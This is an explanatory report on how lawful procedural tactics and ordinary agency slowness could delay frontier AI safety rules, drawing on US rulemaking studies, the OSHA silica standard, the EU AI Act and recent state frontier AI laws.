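# How procedural delay tactics could stall frontier AI safety regulation

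## How a safety rule is made, and which rules cover frontier AI

Frontier AI safety regulation requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess, disclose and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. US statutes usually identify these frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators' concerns include expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, and a model escaping its developer's control.

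A legislature can write safety duties into a statute or tell an agency to write them. Either way, the companies that will be bound by the rules can take part in the process through public comment, petitions, lawsuits, standards committees and negotiations over when the duties start. These procedures catch errors and give affected people a say, but they also take time, and a party that would be better off without the rule may use them only to gain time. Here, a delay tactic means the use of a lawful procedure to gain time, regardless of its merits. Most of what researchers know about such tactics comes from the regulation of drugs, workplaces and pollution, because frontier AI law is only about a year old.

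### From statute to court in the United States

The US limit on silica dust went through every stage. Workers who cut stone or concrete breathe in fine silica, which can cause lung disease and cancer. In 1970 Congress gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) the power to set binding workplace standards and left the agency to choose the limits. OSHA adopted a silica limit in 1971 and decades later set out to tighten it.

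Agency staff first collect the science, estimate costs and draft the rule. If an OSHA rule would burden many small firms, a 1996 law requires a panel where small businesses comment on the draft before the public sees it. OSHA held its silica panel in 2003. Opponents can cause delay at this stage by disputing the studies, asking for new ones, or persuading members of Congress to bar the agency from spending money on the rule.

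The draft of a significant rule then goes to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review. A 1993 executive order gives OIRA 90 days but permits extensions, and nobody can enforce the limit in court. Companies and advocacy groups can ask for meetings with OIRA while it holds a draft. OSHA sent OIRA its silica proposal in February 2011 and could not publish it until late summer 2013.

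In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send comments, and the agency must answer the significant ones before it issues a final rule. A court can annul a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so each substantial comment adds to the agency's work. Outsiders can send many comments and ask for a longer comment period. After such requests on its proposed silica rule, OSHA moved the comment deadline from December 2013 to January 2014. OSHA's statute also lets anyone who objects to a proposed standard request a public hearing. The silica hearings took about three weeks in the spring of 2014.

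OSHA issued the final silica rule in March 2016, after a second review by OIRA. A major rule normally cannot take effect for 60 days, and Congress can cancel it by joint resolution. The date a rule takes effect also differs from the date firms must comply. The silica rule took effect in June 2016, but construction firms had until June 2017 to comply, a deadline OSHA then moved to September. Most other industries had until 2018.

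Court review came last. Industry groups sued, and so did unions, which wanted a stricter rule. In December 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected all of the industry's objections. A lawsuit does not by itself suspend a US rule. The challenger has to win a stay, which suspends the rule while the case goes on. A challenger who wins the case may get vacatur, which annuls the rule and sends the agency back to an earlier stage. Separately, anyone may petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and the agency has to respond.

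More than seven years passed between the small-business panel and the handover to OIRA, and the rule then spent over two more years at OIRA before the comment period opened. A study that starts at the published proposal would count only the last two and a half years and would miss any earlier lobbying, which leaves far fewer traces than comments or lawsuits do.

### The European route

The European Union's AI Act shows how the EU makes a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the only body that can propose most EU laws. It published its proposal for the Act in April 2021, after a consultation and an impact assessment. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each drafted amendments and had to agree on one text. They negotiated mostly in closed three-way talks with the Commission and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered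 into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the proposal.

Outsiders delay EU legislation mainly by persuasion. A company that wins over one large national government, or a bloc of members of Parliament, can get a settled article reopened. EU legislators don't share US agencies' duty to answer every significant comment or risk having the rule annulled, so a flood of comments probably delays them less.

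Much of a law's detail is settled after adoption. The Commission can supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts. Under the AI Act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object to these, and either can extend that period by three more. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying the law, and a committee of national officials votes on them. Separately, the Commission asks European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, and a firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Experts from the regulated companies sit on the drafting committees, which work by consensus, so a determined minority can slow them down.

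A legal duty takes effect on its date of application even if the related standard is unfinished. But an unfinished standard gives companies a good argument for delaying that date, and EU legislators have already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Court review is less useful for delaying laws in Europe than in the United States. A company has two months to ask the EU courts to annul an act, and it must usually show that the act concerns it directly and individually, which is hard to do against a general law. Suing does not suspend the act unless the court orders it. Companies can also challenge the act's validity in a national court, which may refer the question to the Court of Justice. This suggests that opponents of an EU law have better chances to delay it before adoption and around the date it starts to apply than afterwards.

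### Duties that bind without a rule

No employer had to meet the new silica limit until OSHA finished its rule, whatever Congress had intended in 1970. Other duties are self-executing, meaning that they bind from the date in the statute without further agency action. Opponents of a duty that depends on a rule can try to delay it at every stage from drafting to court review. Most of those stages don't exist for a self-executing duty, so its opponents can only ask the legislature to amend the statute or postpone its date, challenge the statute's constitutionality, or seek preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

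The US frontier laws are mostly self-executing. California's statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), orders large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. No agency has to define the framework first. The state's Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations, but only to recognise federal reporting rules as equivalent. New York gives its regulator more discretion. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may issue rules "as needed" and consider extra reporting duties, but the main duties apply even if it issues none.

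Some dependence on agencies remains. A large developer in New York must file a disclosure statement in a form that the office prescribes, so a slow office could have delayed that filing. But the office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law requires a similar filing.

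The time saved can be large. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it applied from the following January, less than a year in all. That somewhat understates how long the legislation took, because the governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Counting from that bill, the process took nearly two years, still far less than the silica rule.

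Self-execution also makes a law harder to revise. The California statute itself sets the 10^26 threshold, and under the text in AGORA the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, which legislators must then pass. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust the corresponding threshold in the AI Act by delegated act. A legislature can also lose the time that self-execution saves by setting a late effective date. The original RAISE Act was to take effect ninety days after becoming law, and the New York State Senate's amended text changes that to 1 January 2027. The amendment includes no reason for the change, so it doesn't prove a delay tactic, but it shows that a tactic to delay a self-executing law would have to target the legislation itself, such as its effective date.

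### The laws that exist in December 2026

Three US states and the EU have enacted duties aimed at frontier models or their near equivalents. The state laws use almost the same definitions and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

- California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, the date given in the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
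- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties resemble California's, with a 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents where California allows 15 days.
- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026 and adds a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, a gap that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also points out.
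- The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine their providers since August 2026. All providers must document their models. Those whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Illinois legislators set the state's staggered dates in the statute itself. The section on frameworks in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens with the date of 1 January 2028, eighteen months after the governor signed the act, and no agency procedure accounts for that delay.

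Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states on 2 December 2026 as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The pending FRONTIER Act would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). If Congress passes a law that leaves the details to an agency, the long US rulemaking sequence will apply to frontier AI in full.

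### An argument in four premises

The worry that procedure could stall frontier AI safety rules comes down to this argument:

1. Safety rules take years to make.
2. Opponents can lengthen that time by using lawful procedures.
3. AI changes substantially in the meantime.
4. A rule that arrives late protects people less.

If all four premises hold, AI safety rules may come too late or be out of date when they come, and companies that prefer no rules have the means to cause this. Without the premise about opponents, the other three still support a milder conclusion, that AI rules may lag because rulemaking is slow. The remedy would then be more staff or simpler procedure, and limits on petitions or lawsuits would do little good.

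How long a rule takes depends heavily on where the count starts. The silica rule took two and a half years from proposal to final text, and more than twelve from the small-business panel. Many US administrative lawyers believe that added procedure and court review have made rulemaking so slow and costly that agencies avoid it, a thesis they call ossification. Long durations across many rules would support the thesis, as would signs that agencies drop projects or turn to informal guidance. If most rules finish within a year or two and only a few contested ones take much longer, the thesis holds only for those few. It also matters less where legal duties apply without an agency rule, which is currently the case for most US frontier AI law.

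Whether opponents can lengthen the process is the hardest of the four to establish. A fierce fight over a slow rule is weak evidence, because industries tend to fight hardest against costly and technically difficult rules, which might have taken just as long without opposition. Better evidence comes from comparing similar rules that did and did not attract the tactic, or from direct effects, such as a court suspending a rule on a known date. Intent needs separate proof, since a company may sue because it thinks the agency got the law wrong. The premise would be weaker if heavily contested rules took no longer than others, or if most of the time passed before outsiders could do much.

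Even people who disagree about regulating AI agree that it changes quickly. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, calls it a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year federal bar on state AI laws by saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Neither remark is a measurement, and fast progress makes a rule outdated only if it changes what the rule regulates. A rule that prescribes a particular test can go out of date within months, while a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours might suit several generations of models. Evidence that AI outpaces rules would be provisions that have stopped fitting, such as a computing threshold that no longer picks out the most capable models. Old provisions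 that still fit would be evidence against it, however far the models had advanced.

The harm from a late rule depends on what happens while the rule is missing. Legislators in both California and New York found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and a year's delay does less harm where a rule mostly confirms existing practice. But they also found that not all developers provided consistent information, and a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time. Companies may also prepare for a rule before it binds them, which would reduce the effect of delay. Some delay improves the rule. For example, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models, and the Council and Parliament added them during the negotiations. The best evidence that delay matters would be harm that occurred in the interval and that the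 finished rule would have prevented. For catastrophic risks, that evidence may not exist until it is too late to use, so the case has to rest partly on smaller incidents and on other industries where regulators acted late.

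## How long United States agencies take to write rules

US agencies finish most rules within two years of proposing them. The kind of rule that Congress might order for frontier AI takes longer, often four to six years from the agency's first work on the subject. Researchers' estimates of the average time range from eight months to almost eight years, mostly because they measure from different starting points and count different rules.

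### From proposal to final rule

Agencies publish proposed and final rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, so researchers usually measure the time between the two publications. In an early study, published in 1992, Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong found that 150 rules the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed between 1986 and 1989 took an average of 523 days from proposal to final rule.

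O'Connell (2008), in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, cites that figure beside her own figures for ten agencies from 1983 to 2003. She used the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list in which federal agencies report the rules they are working on. The Commerce Department averaged 244 days from proposal to completion, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 466 and the EPA 622. Only the Department of Health and Human Services averaged more than two years, at 761 days.

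A 2010 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee covered every federal agency and 14,495 rules begun between 1988 and 2006. Agencies finished the majority "well within 2 years", according to a passage that the legal scholar Cary Coglianese quotes in his Jotwell review of the study. *Ossification's Demise* (Johnson 2008) found that the EPA generally finished its rules from 2001 to 2005 in one and a half to two years, and that the rules with the heaviest procedural requirements didn't take much longer than the rest.

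The longest run of data comes from the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covers 2,718 of the department's rules from 1950 to 1990. Of the rules proposed before 1976, about 80 percent were final within 200 days and 90 percent within a year. Of those proposed later, about 40 percent were final within 200 days, 65 percent within a year and 90 percent within roughly two years.

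### Starting the clock earlier

All of these counts miss the time an agency spends before it proposes a rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to include that time in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study of the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO started counting from the first public sign of each project, usually a request for information or an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks for views before it has a draft. Where OSHA had issued neither, GAO used the first entry on the agency's regulatory agenda.

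Counted that way, a standard took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, compared with 39 months when counted from the proposal. The slowest took 19 years, and 16 of the 58 took more than ten years, based on GAO's dates. The fastest, a 1989 update of exposure limits, took 15 months, but a court later struck it down.

OSHA takes a long time to propose a rule for some unusual reasons. The courts require it to show that a standard is technologically and economically feasible in each industry it covers. Its staff gather much of the evidence by visiting workplaces, generally with the employer's consent. OSHA officials told GAO that designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year.

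Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants in 2011. Pierce (2012) reports in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the agency took about four years to propose a rule and another year and a half to finalize it. The EPA therefore spent nearly three quarters of its time before the proposal, compared with more than half for OSHA.

*Unsafe Delays* (2016), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger rules, measures how long rules took from their first entry in the Unified Agenda, using twenty years of entries. Agencies completed 18,146 of the rules in the sample, in 1.7 years on average. The 736 economically significant rules, mostly those with a yearly effect of at least $100 million on the economy, took 2.4 years on average, according to the group's president in his testimony to a congressional committee (Weissman, *Written Testimony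 of Robert Weissman*, 2016). The average was 3.8 years at the EPA and 5.4 at the Labor Department, which includes OSHA.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, studied 361 rules of the same size from 2005 to 2014. The median rule took 401 days, about thirteen months. Its analysts concluded that slow rulemaking was a problem at certain agencies rather than across the government.

| Study | Rules counted | Clock starts | Time to final rule |
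|---|---|---|---|
| Kerwin and Furlong | 150 EPA rules, completed 1986–1989 | Proposal | Mean 523 days |
| O'Connell | Ten agencies, 1983–2003 | Proposal | Mean 244 days (Commerce) to 761 days (Health and Human Services) |
| Johnson | EPA rules, 2001–2005 | Proposal | Generally 1.5 to 2 years |
| Yackee and Yackee, 2010 study | 14,495 rules, all agencies, begun 1988–2006 | Proposal | Most well within 2 years |
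| Yackee and Yackee, 2012 study | 2,718 Interior rules, 1950–1990 | Proposal | 90% within 1 year before 1976, within about 2 years afterwards |
| Wagner, Barnes and Peters | 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants | Agency's first work on the rule | Mean about 5.5 years |
| GAO | 58 significant OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public notice | Mean 93 months (39 from proposal) |
| Public Citizen | 736 economically significant rules, 1996–2016 | First agenda entry | Mean 2.4 years (3.8 at the EPA) |
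| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First agenda entry | Median 401 days |

### Long tails, routine rules and rules that never appear

Cato's figure of thirteen months and Public Citizen's figure of 2.4 years can both be right. Cato's is a median, the time taken by the middle rule, so it barely depends on how long the slowest rules took. In Cato's sample, 167 of the 361 rules took less than a year, but 34 took five to ten years and six took more than ten. Those 40 slow rules took at least 230 years in total, which accounts for more than seven months of the sample's mean. If each of them had taken only two years, the median would still be 401 days.

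The median is the better guide to how long a typical major rule takes, but a contested safety rule is more likely than most to take much longer. Cato's analysts say that OSHA's rules almost always provoke strong industry opposition. The four rules that OSHA issued during the ten years they studied took a decade on average.

The average also depends on the mix of agencies. Health and Human Services was the slowest of O'Connell's ten agencies, yet its economically significant rules took only 1.7 years on average in Public Citizen's data. This is probably because many of them are yearly updates to Medicare payment rates, which have to be ready by a fixed date. The department issued 262 of the 736 economically significant rules. Without them, the average rises from 2.4 years to about 2.8.

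The Commerce Department's 244-day average is the shortest in O'Connell's list, but many of the department's rules set catch limits and seasons for fisheries, so the figure is almost no help in estimating how fast it could write a rule for AI developers.

Minor rules far outnumber major ones in any count of all rules. Only about one in 25 completed rules in Public Citizen's data was economically significant. The proportions look similar today. Agencies published 340 final and 142 proposed rules in June 2026, and the Federal Register flagged only 33 rules as significant, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026).

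The flag is a rough filter. In May the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed licensing rules for microreactors, a new class of small nuclear reactor. The proposal ran to 139 pages and, by the Yale Journal on Regulation's count, contained 625 separate duties, more than any other rule that month. It had no flag, so a study of flagged rules would leave it out.

Average times vary with the sample, even within one organisation's figures. Public Citizen's *'Midnight Rules' Take Years to Cross the Finish Line* covers economically significant rules that OIRA reviewed between 1999 and 2015. Rules finished during a presidential transition took 3.6 years on average, and the others took 2.8. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that Public Citizen had excluded data and used arbitrary timelines. It cited an efficiency rule for clothes washers that went from proposal to final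 text in 97 days. That example mainly shows how much the starting point matters, since the Energy Department's economically significant rules took five years on average from their first agenda entry.

Public Citizen also reported that major rules were taking longer, averaging 3.2 years for those completed in 2014, 3.4 in 2015 and 3.8 in the first part of 2016. Part of the rise may come from its sample, which included only rules begun and finished from 1996 onwards. The longest time a rule in the sample could have taken therefore rose from five years for one completed in 2001 to twenty for one completed in 2016.

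The averages in the table cover only finished rules. Public Citizen's data also contained 6,165 unfinished rulemakings, a quarter of the total, with an average age of 3.2 years. GAO's averages left out the silica standard because it was also unfinished at the time. OSHA officials told GAO that staff had been working on it since 1997, so by the time it became final, it had taken as long as the slowest standard on GAO's list.

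Data on rulemaking times leave out rules that an agency never attempts. Johnson points out that the EPA's fairly quick rules of 2001 to 2005 don't prove that rulemaking had become easier, since the agency's times would also have fallen if it had been avoiding the most contentious subjects.

Averages of completed rules leave out proposals that agencies never finished, including one aimed at frontier AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report regularly on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

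### The dispute over ossification

The law professor Thomas McGarity set out the standard version of the ossification thesis in 1992, writing that rulemaking had become "increasingly rigid and burdensome" over the previous fifteen years. Congress and the White House had added required analyses. Courts had begun to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning, so agencies had to assemble a record that could withstand technical attack. McGarity blamed these demands for delays, abandoned proposals, failures to regulate at all, and the use of informal documents where a rule would have been proper.

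The Yackees looked for each of these effects in the Interior data by comparing rules proposed before 1976 with those proposed afterwards, because the literature dated ossification to the mid-1970s. Interior proposed over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period and finished about 88 percent of them, compared with about 89 percent in the early period. It also didn't issue noticeably more regulations without public comment.

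Only the delay had clearly grown, and the Yackees doubted that it was excessive. McGarity had written that the Federal Trade Commission usually took one to two years to get from proposal to final rule in the 1960s, and had complained that an average rule might take five years by the time he was writing. Only 17 of the Interior rules, less than one percent, took five years or more.

The Yackees also suggest that the extra time may have led to better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service, part of the Interior Department, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency now had to answer comments. In a 1959 rule, the agency stated only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without saying what they were.

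Richard Pierce, an administrative law scholar who had long accepted the ossification thesis, replied that the Yackees had tested the wrong claim. He conceded that the thesis's supporters, himself included, had often described it too broadly. Noncontroversial rules move quickly, he wrote, and ossification affects only high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred economically significant ones each year. This narrows the thesis to a small minority of rules, but it also means that a sample full of hunting, grazing and park regulations can't show whether the thesis is true.

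Pierce also objected that the Yackees started counting too late, and the GAO and EPA figures confirm this. But his suggestion that most Interior rules really took six to eight years is weak. He based it on the EPA's ratio of four years before a proposal to one and a half after it. This assumes that a park regulation needs as much preparation as a limit on toxic emissions. He also applied the ratio to a period of two years after the proposal, by which time about 90 percent of the later rules were final. Most of those rules became final within a year of being proposed, so even with the EPA's ratio they would have taken less than four years in all.

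Pierce also argued that 1976 was the wrong dividing line because courts had burdened rulemaking before then and the Supreme Court removed some of the burdens in 1973 and 1978. But the Interior Department finalized nine in ten of its rules from the earlier period within a year, so any earlier burden did little to slow it.

In 2012 Pierce called for a systematic study of economically significant rules. The Public Citizen and Cato counts partly provide one, and they support a narrower thesis than his. Long delays are the exception even among major rules, and they are concentrated at agencies such as OSHA and the EPA, which regulate technical hazards and face organised opposition.

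Whether procedure causes those delays is less clear. The Yackees' 2010 study controlled for agency budgets, deadlines and other influences and found that rules subject to OIRA review and similar requirements usually finished sooner than others. OIRA review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules still unfinished after about 21 months. Coglianese reports the Yackees' guess that agencies give more attention to rules that the White House will review. Kerwin and Furlong had also found almost no link between OIRA review and how long EPA rules took.

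Economically significant rules that began with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, almost twice as long as those that didn't. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* points out that the notice may slow a rule down, or agencies may issue one mainly for rules that are unusually complicated or contentious.

The best evidence that agencies retreat from rulemaking comes from OSHA. Of the 58 OSHA standards that GAO studied, 47 were issued between 1981 and 1999, about two and a half a year, and only 11 in the next eleven years, or one a year. Several experts and officials told GAO that OSHA was reluctant as an institution to set standards after defeats in court. Interior's rising output is evidence against such a retreat, but much of that output came from listing species under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which gave the department a large new task. The number of rules Interior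 issued seemed to follow what Congress wanted, so it is a poor measure of how hard each rule was to write.

State agencies matter here because states wrote the first US frontier AI laws. A 2002 study by Stuart Shapiro matched states with different procedural requirements. Coglianese, who calls the study well designed, reports that party politics affected the pace of state rulemaking and procedure did not. If so, added procedure would do little to delay a governor who wants AI rules, but a state agency might not keep up its pace after an election.

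### Rules finished in 2026

Agencies can still move quickly. In May 2026 the Interior Department finished repealing a 2024 conservation rule for public lands, eight months after proposing the repeal. In June the Medicaid agency introduced federal work requirements through an interim final rule, without proposing it first, and set a start date less than two months away.

Both changes had the administration's backing, and neither put new safety duties on companies. Rachel Potter analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017). She found that agencies hurry to finish a rule when the political climate favours it and delay it when it doesn't, hoping the climate will improve. The eight months for the Interior repeal are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI safety rule would take under an administration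 indifferent to it. O'Connell and Jacob Gersen also found that rules take longer if control of the White House or Congress changes hands after the proposal.

### The older rules closest to a frontier AI rule

A frontier AI safety rule would cover a new technology, involve technical questions that few officials understand well, and impose most of its cost on a handful of companies. No older rule has all three features.

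The rule closest in content to a frontier AI safety rule is probably OSHA's 1992 standard on highly hazardous chemicals. It requires plant operators to analyse how their processes could fail, write operating procedures and investigate incidents, much as the state AI laws require developers to write and follow a safety framework. GAO gives its total time as 4.3 years, although the start date on GAO's list, October 1986, implies 5.3. OSHA issued the final standard about nineteen months after proposing it. However, the standard covered thousands of plants, and chemical accidents had already shown what could go wrong.

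The EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants are a better match for frontier AI regulation in cost and technical difficulty. Each applies to a single category of industry, sometimes with only a few plants, and sets limits based on what control equipment can achieve. These rules took about five and a half years on average, which may be the best single figure for a technical federal rule with concentrated costs, though the EPA already knew the industries it was regulating.

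The Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The Interior Department proposed standards for blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well, in April 2015 and finished them a year later, six years after the disaster. Weissman lists these standards among the rules that came too late, but Interior had issued a narrower interim safety rule within six months of the blowout.

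Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis is the most hopeful comparison. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered rules on complicated products, and much of their cost fell on large banks. Cato's analysts count 26 major rules finished under it by the end of 2012 and credit the administration's determination. Other Dodd-Frank rules were still unfinished in mid-2016, as Weissman told Congress. Bank regulators also had experienced staff and inspection powers from the start, and an agency new to AI would have to build up both.

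Statutory deadlines may explain some of that speed. Nine of the 58 OSHA standards GAO reviewed had a timetable from Congress or a court, and those nine took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. Part of the gap may reflect which rules get deadlines, since Congress tends to set them for problems that already have its attention. Congress also waived some of the usual procedure for at least three of the nine.

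OSHA's overall average of almost eight years is probably too pessimistic for AI, because OSHA has to prove feasibility industry by industry and a frontier rule would cover only one industry with few firms. But an AI regulator would depend on those firms for most of its evidence, as OSHA does when it asks employers for permission to visit. A contested federal rule on frontier AI would probably take four to six years from the start of work, or about two if Congress sets a deadline and the administration wants the rule. A rule that took more than ten years would be unusual, but more than a quarter of the OSHA standards that GAO studied took that long.

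## Telling a delay tactic from ordinary slowness

A contested federal rule on frontier AI might take four to six years, but it would need some of that time even if nobody opposed it. To estimate how much time opponents add, researchers need a way to tell delay caused by tactics from delay caused by honest objections, hard technical problems or short staffing at the agency.

### What makes it a tactic

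The simplest test is whether the party would have used the procedure if it had caused no delay. If a court could decide the next morning, a company that believed a rule was unlawful would still sue, but one that only wanted the extra months would not.

A delay tactic is harder to identify when the objection is valid. Suppose an agency proposes that developers run a particular test for dangerous capabilities, and a developer correctly comments that the test gives different results each time. The agency spends a year fixing it. If the developer would have sent the comment even if the fix had taken an afternoon, it was not using a delay tactic, although it may have welcomed the extra year. But if it found the flaw while the agency was still drafting and waited until the last day for comments because it wanted the delay, the timing was a delay tactic, even though the comment was accurate. Either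 way, the agency has to fix the test to avoid a faulty rule.

Outsiders rarely see a party's motives, which are usually mixed, but they can see whether it raised its objection as early as it could, whether it suggested a fix, and whether it keeps bringing back a point that the agency or a court has already rejected. None of these signs is conclusive. Internal documents would be better evidence, but they seldom become public unless somebody sues.

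Rules also run late when nobody gains from the delay. US law requires agencies to act within a reasonable time, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Agency Delay*, accepts that reasoned decisions need some time. Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, tracked the jobs of the officials whom agencies listed as contacts for economically significant rules, and found that agencies that closely involved more kinds of staff tended to finish sooner. Two equally contested rules could therefore take different amounts of time because their agencies organised the work differently.

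### When delay pays

A party that only wants time can treat the decision as a calculation. Delay pays when:

yearly cost avoided × expected years gained > cost of the procedure

The expected years gained are the chance that the procedure works, multiplied by the time it gains if it does.

Suppose a new rule would cost a developer $20 million a year in testing, audits and staff. A lawsuit would cost $3 million and have a one-in-four chance of winning an eighteen-month stay. The expected delay is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 years, which would save the developer $7.5 million. Suing would therefore be worth the cost even if the developer expected to lose the case. The lawsuit would break even with a 10 percent chance of a stay.

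This depends on the cost recurring every year. If the $20 million were a one-off expense, the developer would still have to pay it when the stay ended and would gain only the interest earned in the meantime. At 8 percent a year, the expected gain would be $600,000, less than the lawsuit costs.

Competition can change the answer by a factor of ten. Suppose the rule also makes the developer wait a month for an outside evaluation before each release, and that it would lose $200 million a year in sales to rivals that released first. The rule now costs it $220 million a year, and suing pays even if the chance of a stay is only 1 percent. But if the rule makes its rivals wait the same month, most of the $200 million loss disappears. A racing developer therefore has most to gain from delaying a rule that binds it but not its competitors.

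A developer that already does most of what a rule requires has little reason to sue. If compliance costs $20 million a year and the developer already spends $19 million of that voluntarily, a year's delay saves it $1 million, which is less than the lawsuit would cost. It may even want the rule sooner, because its rivals would then have to spend the money too.

A short delay helps a rule's opponents much more if it lasts until an election. If a procedure is certain to delay a rule for six months, past a change of administration, and there is an even chance that the new officials will then shelve it for four years, the expected total delay is two and a half years.

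The calculation leaves out the chance of winning outright, which makes lawsuits more attractive, and the downside of antagonising a regulator, which makes them less so. It also covers only outsiders, though officials can benefit from delay too.

### Delay inside government

An agency may slow down its own rule for political reasons. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter explains that agencies do this because the president, Congress and the courts can each overturn a rule or punish the agency that wrote it. She tested this with event history analysis, which estimates how likely an unfinished rule is to be finished at each point in time. She found that rules moved significantly more slowly when any of the three was more inclined to disagree with the agency.

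Some of that slowness could be innocent, since an agency that fears a hostile court might take longer to build a stronger case. Potter reports that the rules' complexity did not explain the delay and that the pattern doesn't fit agencies "working harder" on good policy. But she infers the motive from the pattern, so her study is better evidence about agencies in general than about any one late rule.

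Complexity can also be deliberate. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Potter's later finding that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and run short rulemakings to avoid scrutiny. A researcher who attributes a rule's slow progress to its complexity may therefore overlook the agency's political reasons for making it complicated.

White House review is usually quick. Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, counts 449 reviews in 2025 by the White House budget office, which includes OIRA. A review typically took about two and a half months, within OIRA's 90-day limit. But OIRA kept the silica proposal for more than two years, until after the 2012 presidential election. That timing fits Potter's pattern, although the dates alone can't prove the motive.

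Officials also disagree with one another. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

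Even rescinding a rule can take a long time. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era set of limits on chip exports, and would not enforce it in the meantime. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that the original rule was still legally in effect. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalised the rescission on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. The government had little reason to hurry because BIS had already stopped enforcing the rule.

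Congress tries to prevent agency delay by setting deadlines. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines generally speed agencies up, but only modestly. The much larger differences in how long OSHA's standards took therefore probably had other causes too. Agencies with a deadline are also more likely to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Gersen and O'Connell add that deadlines shift staff and money away from work without deadlines.

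In a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Scott Atherley estimated that agencies met fewer than half of the rulemaking deadlines Congress set between 1995 and 2014, and missed more than 1,400. They met nearly 80 percent of the deadlines courts set, according to the institute's *Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines half the time*. The comparison may overstate how well court deadlines work, since a judge can set a date after hearing what the agency can manage.

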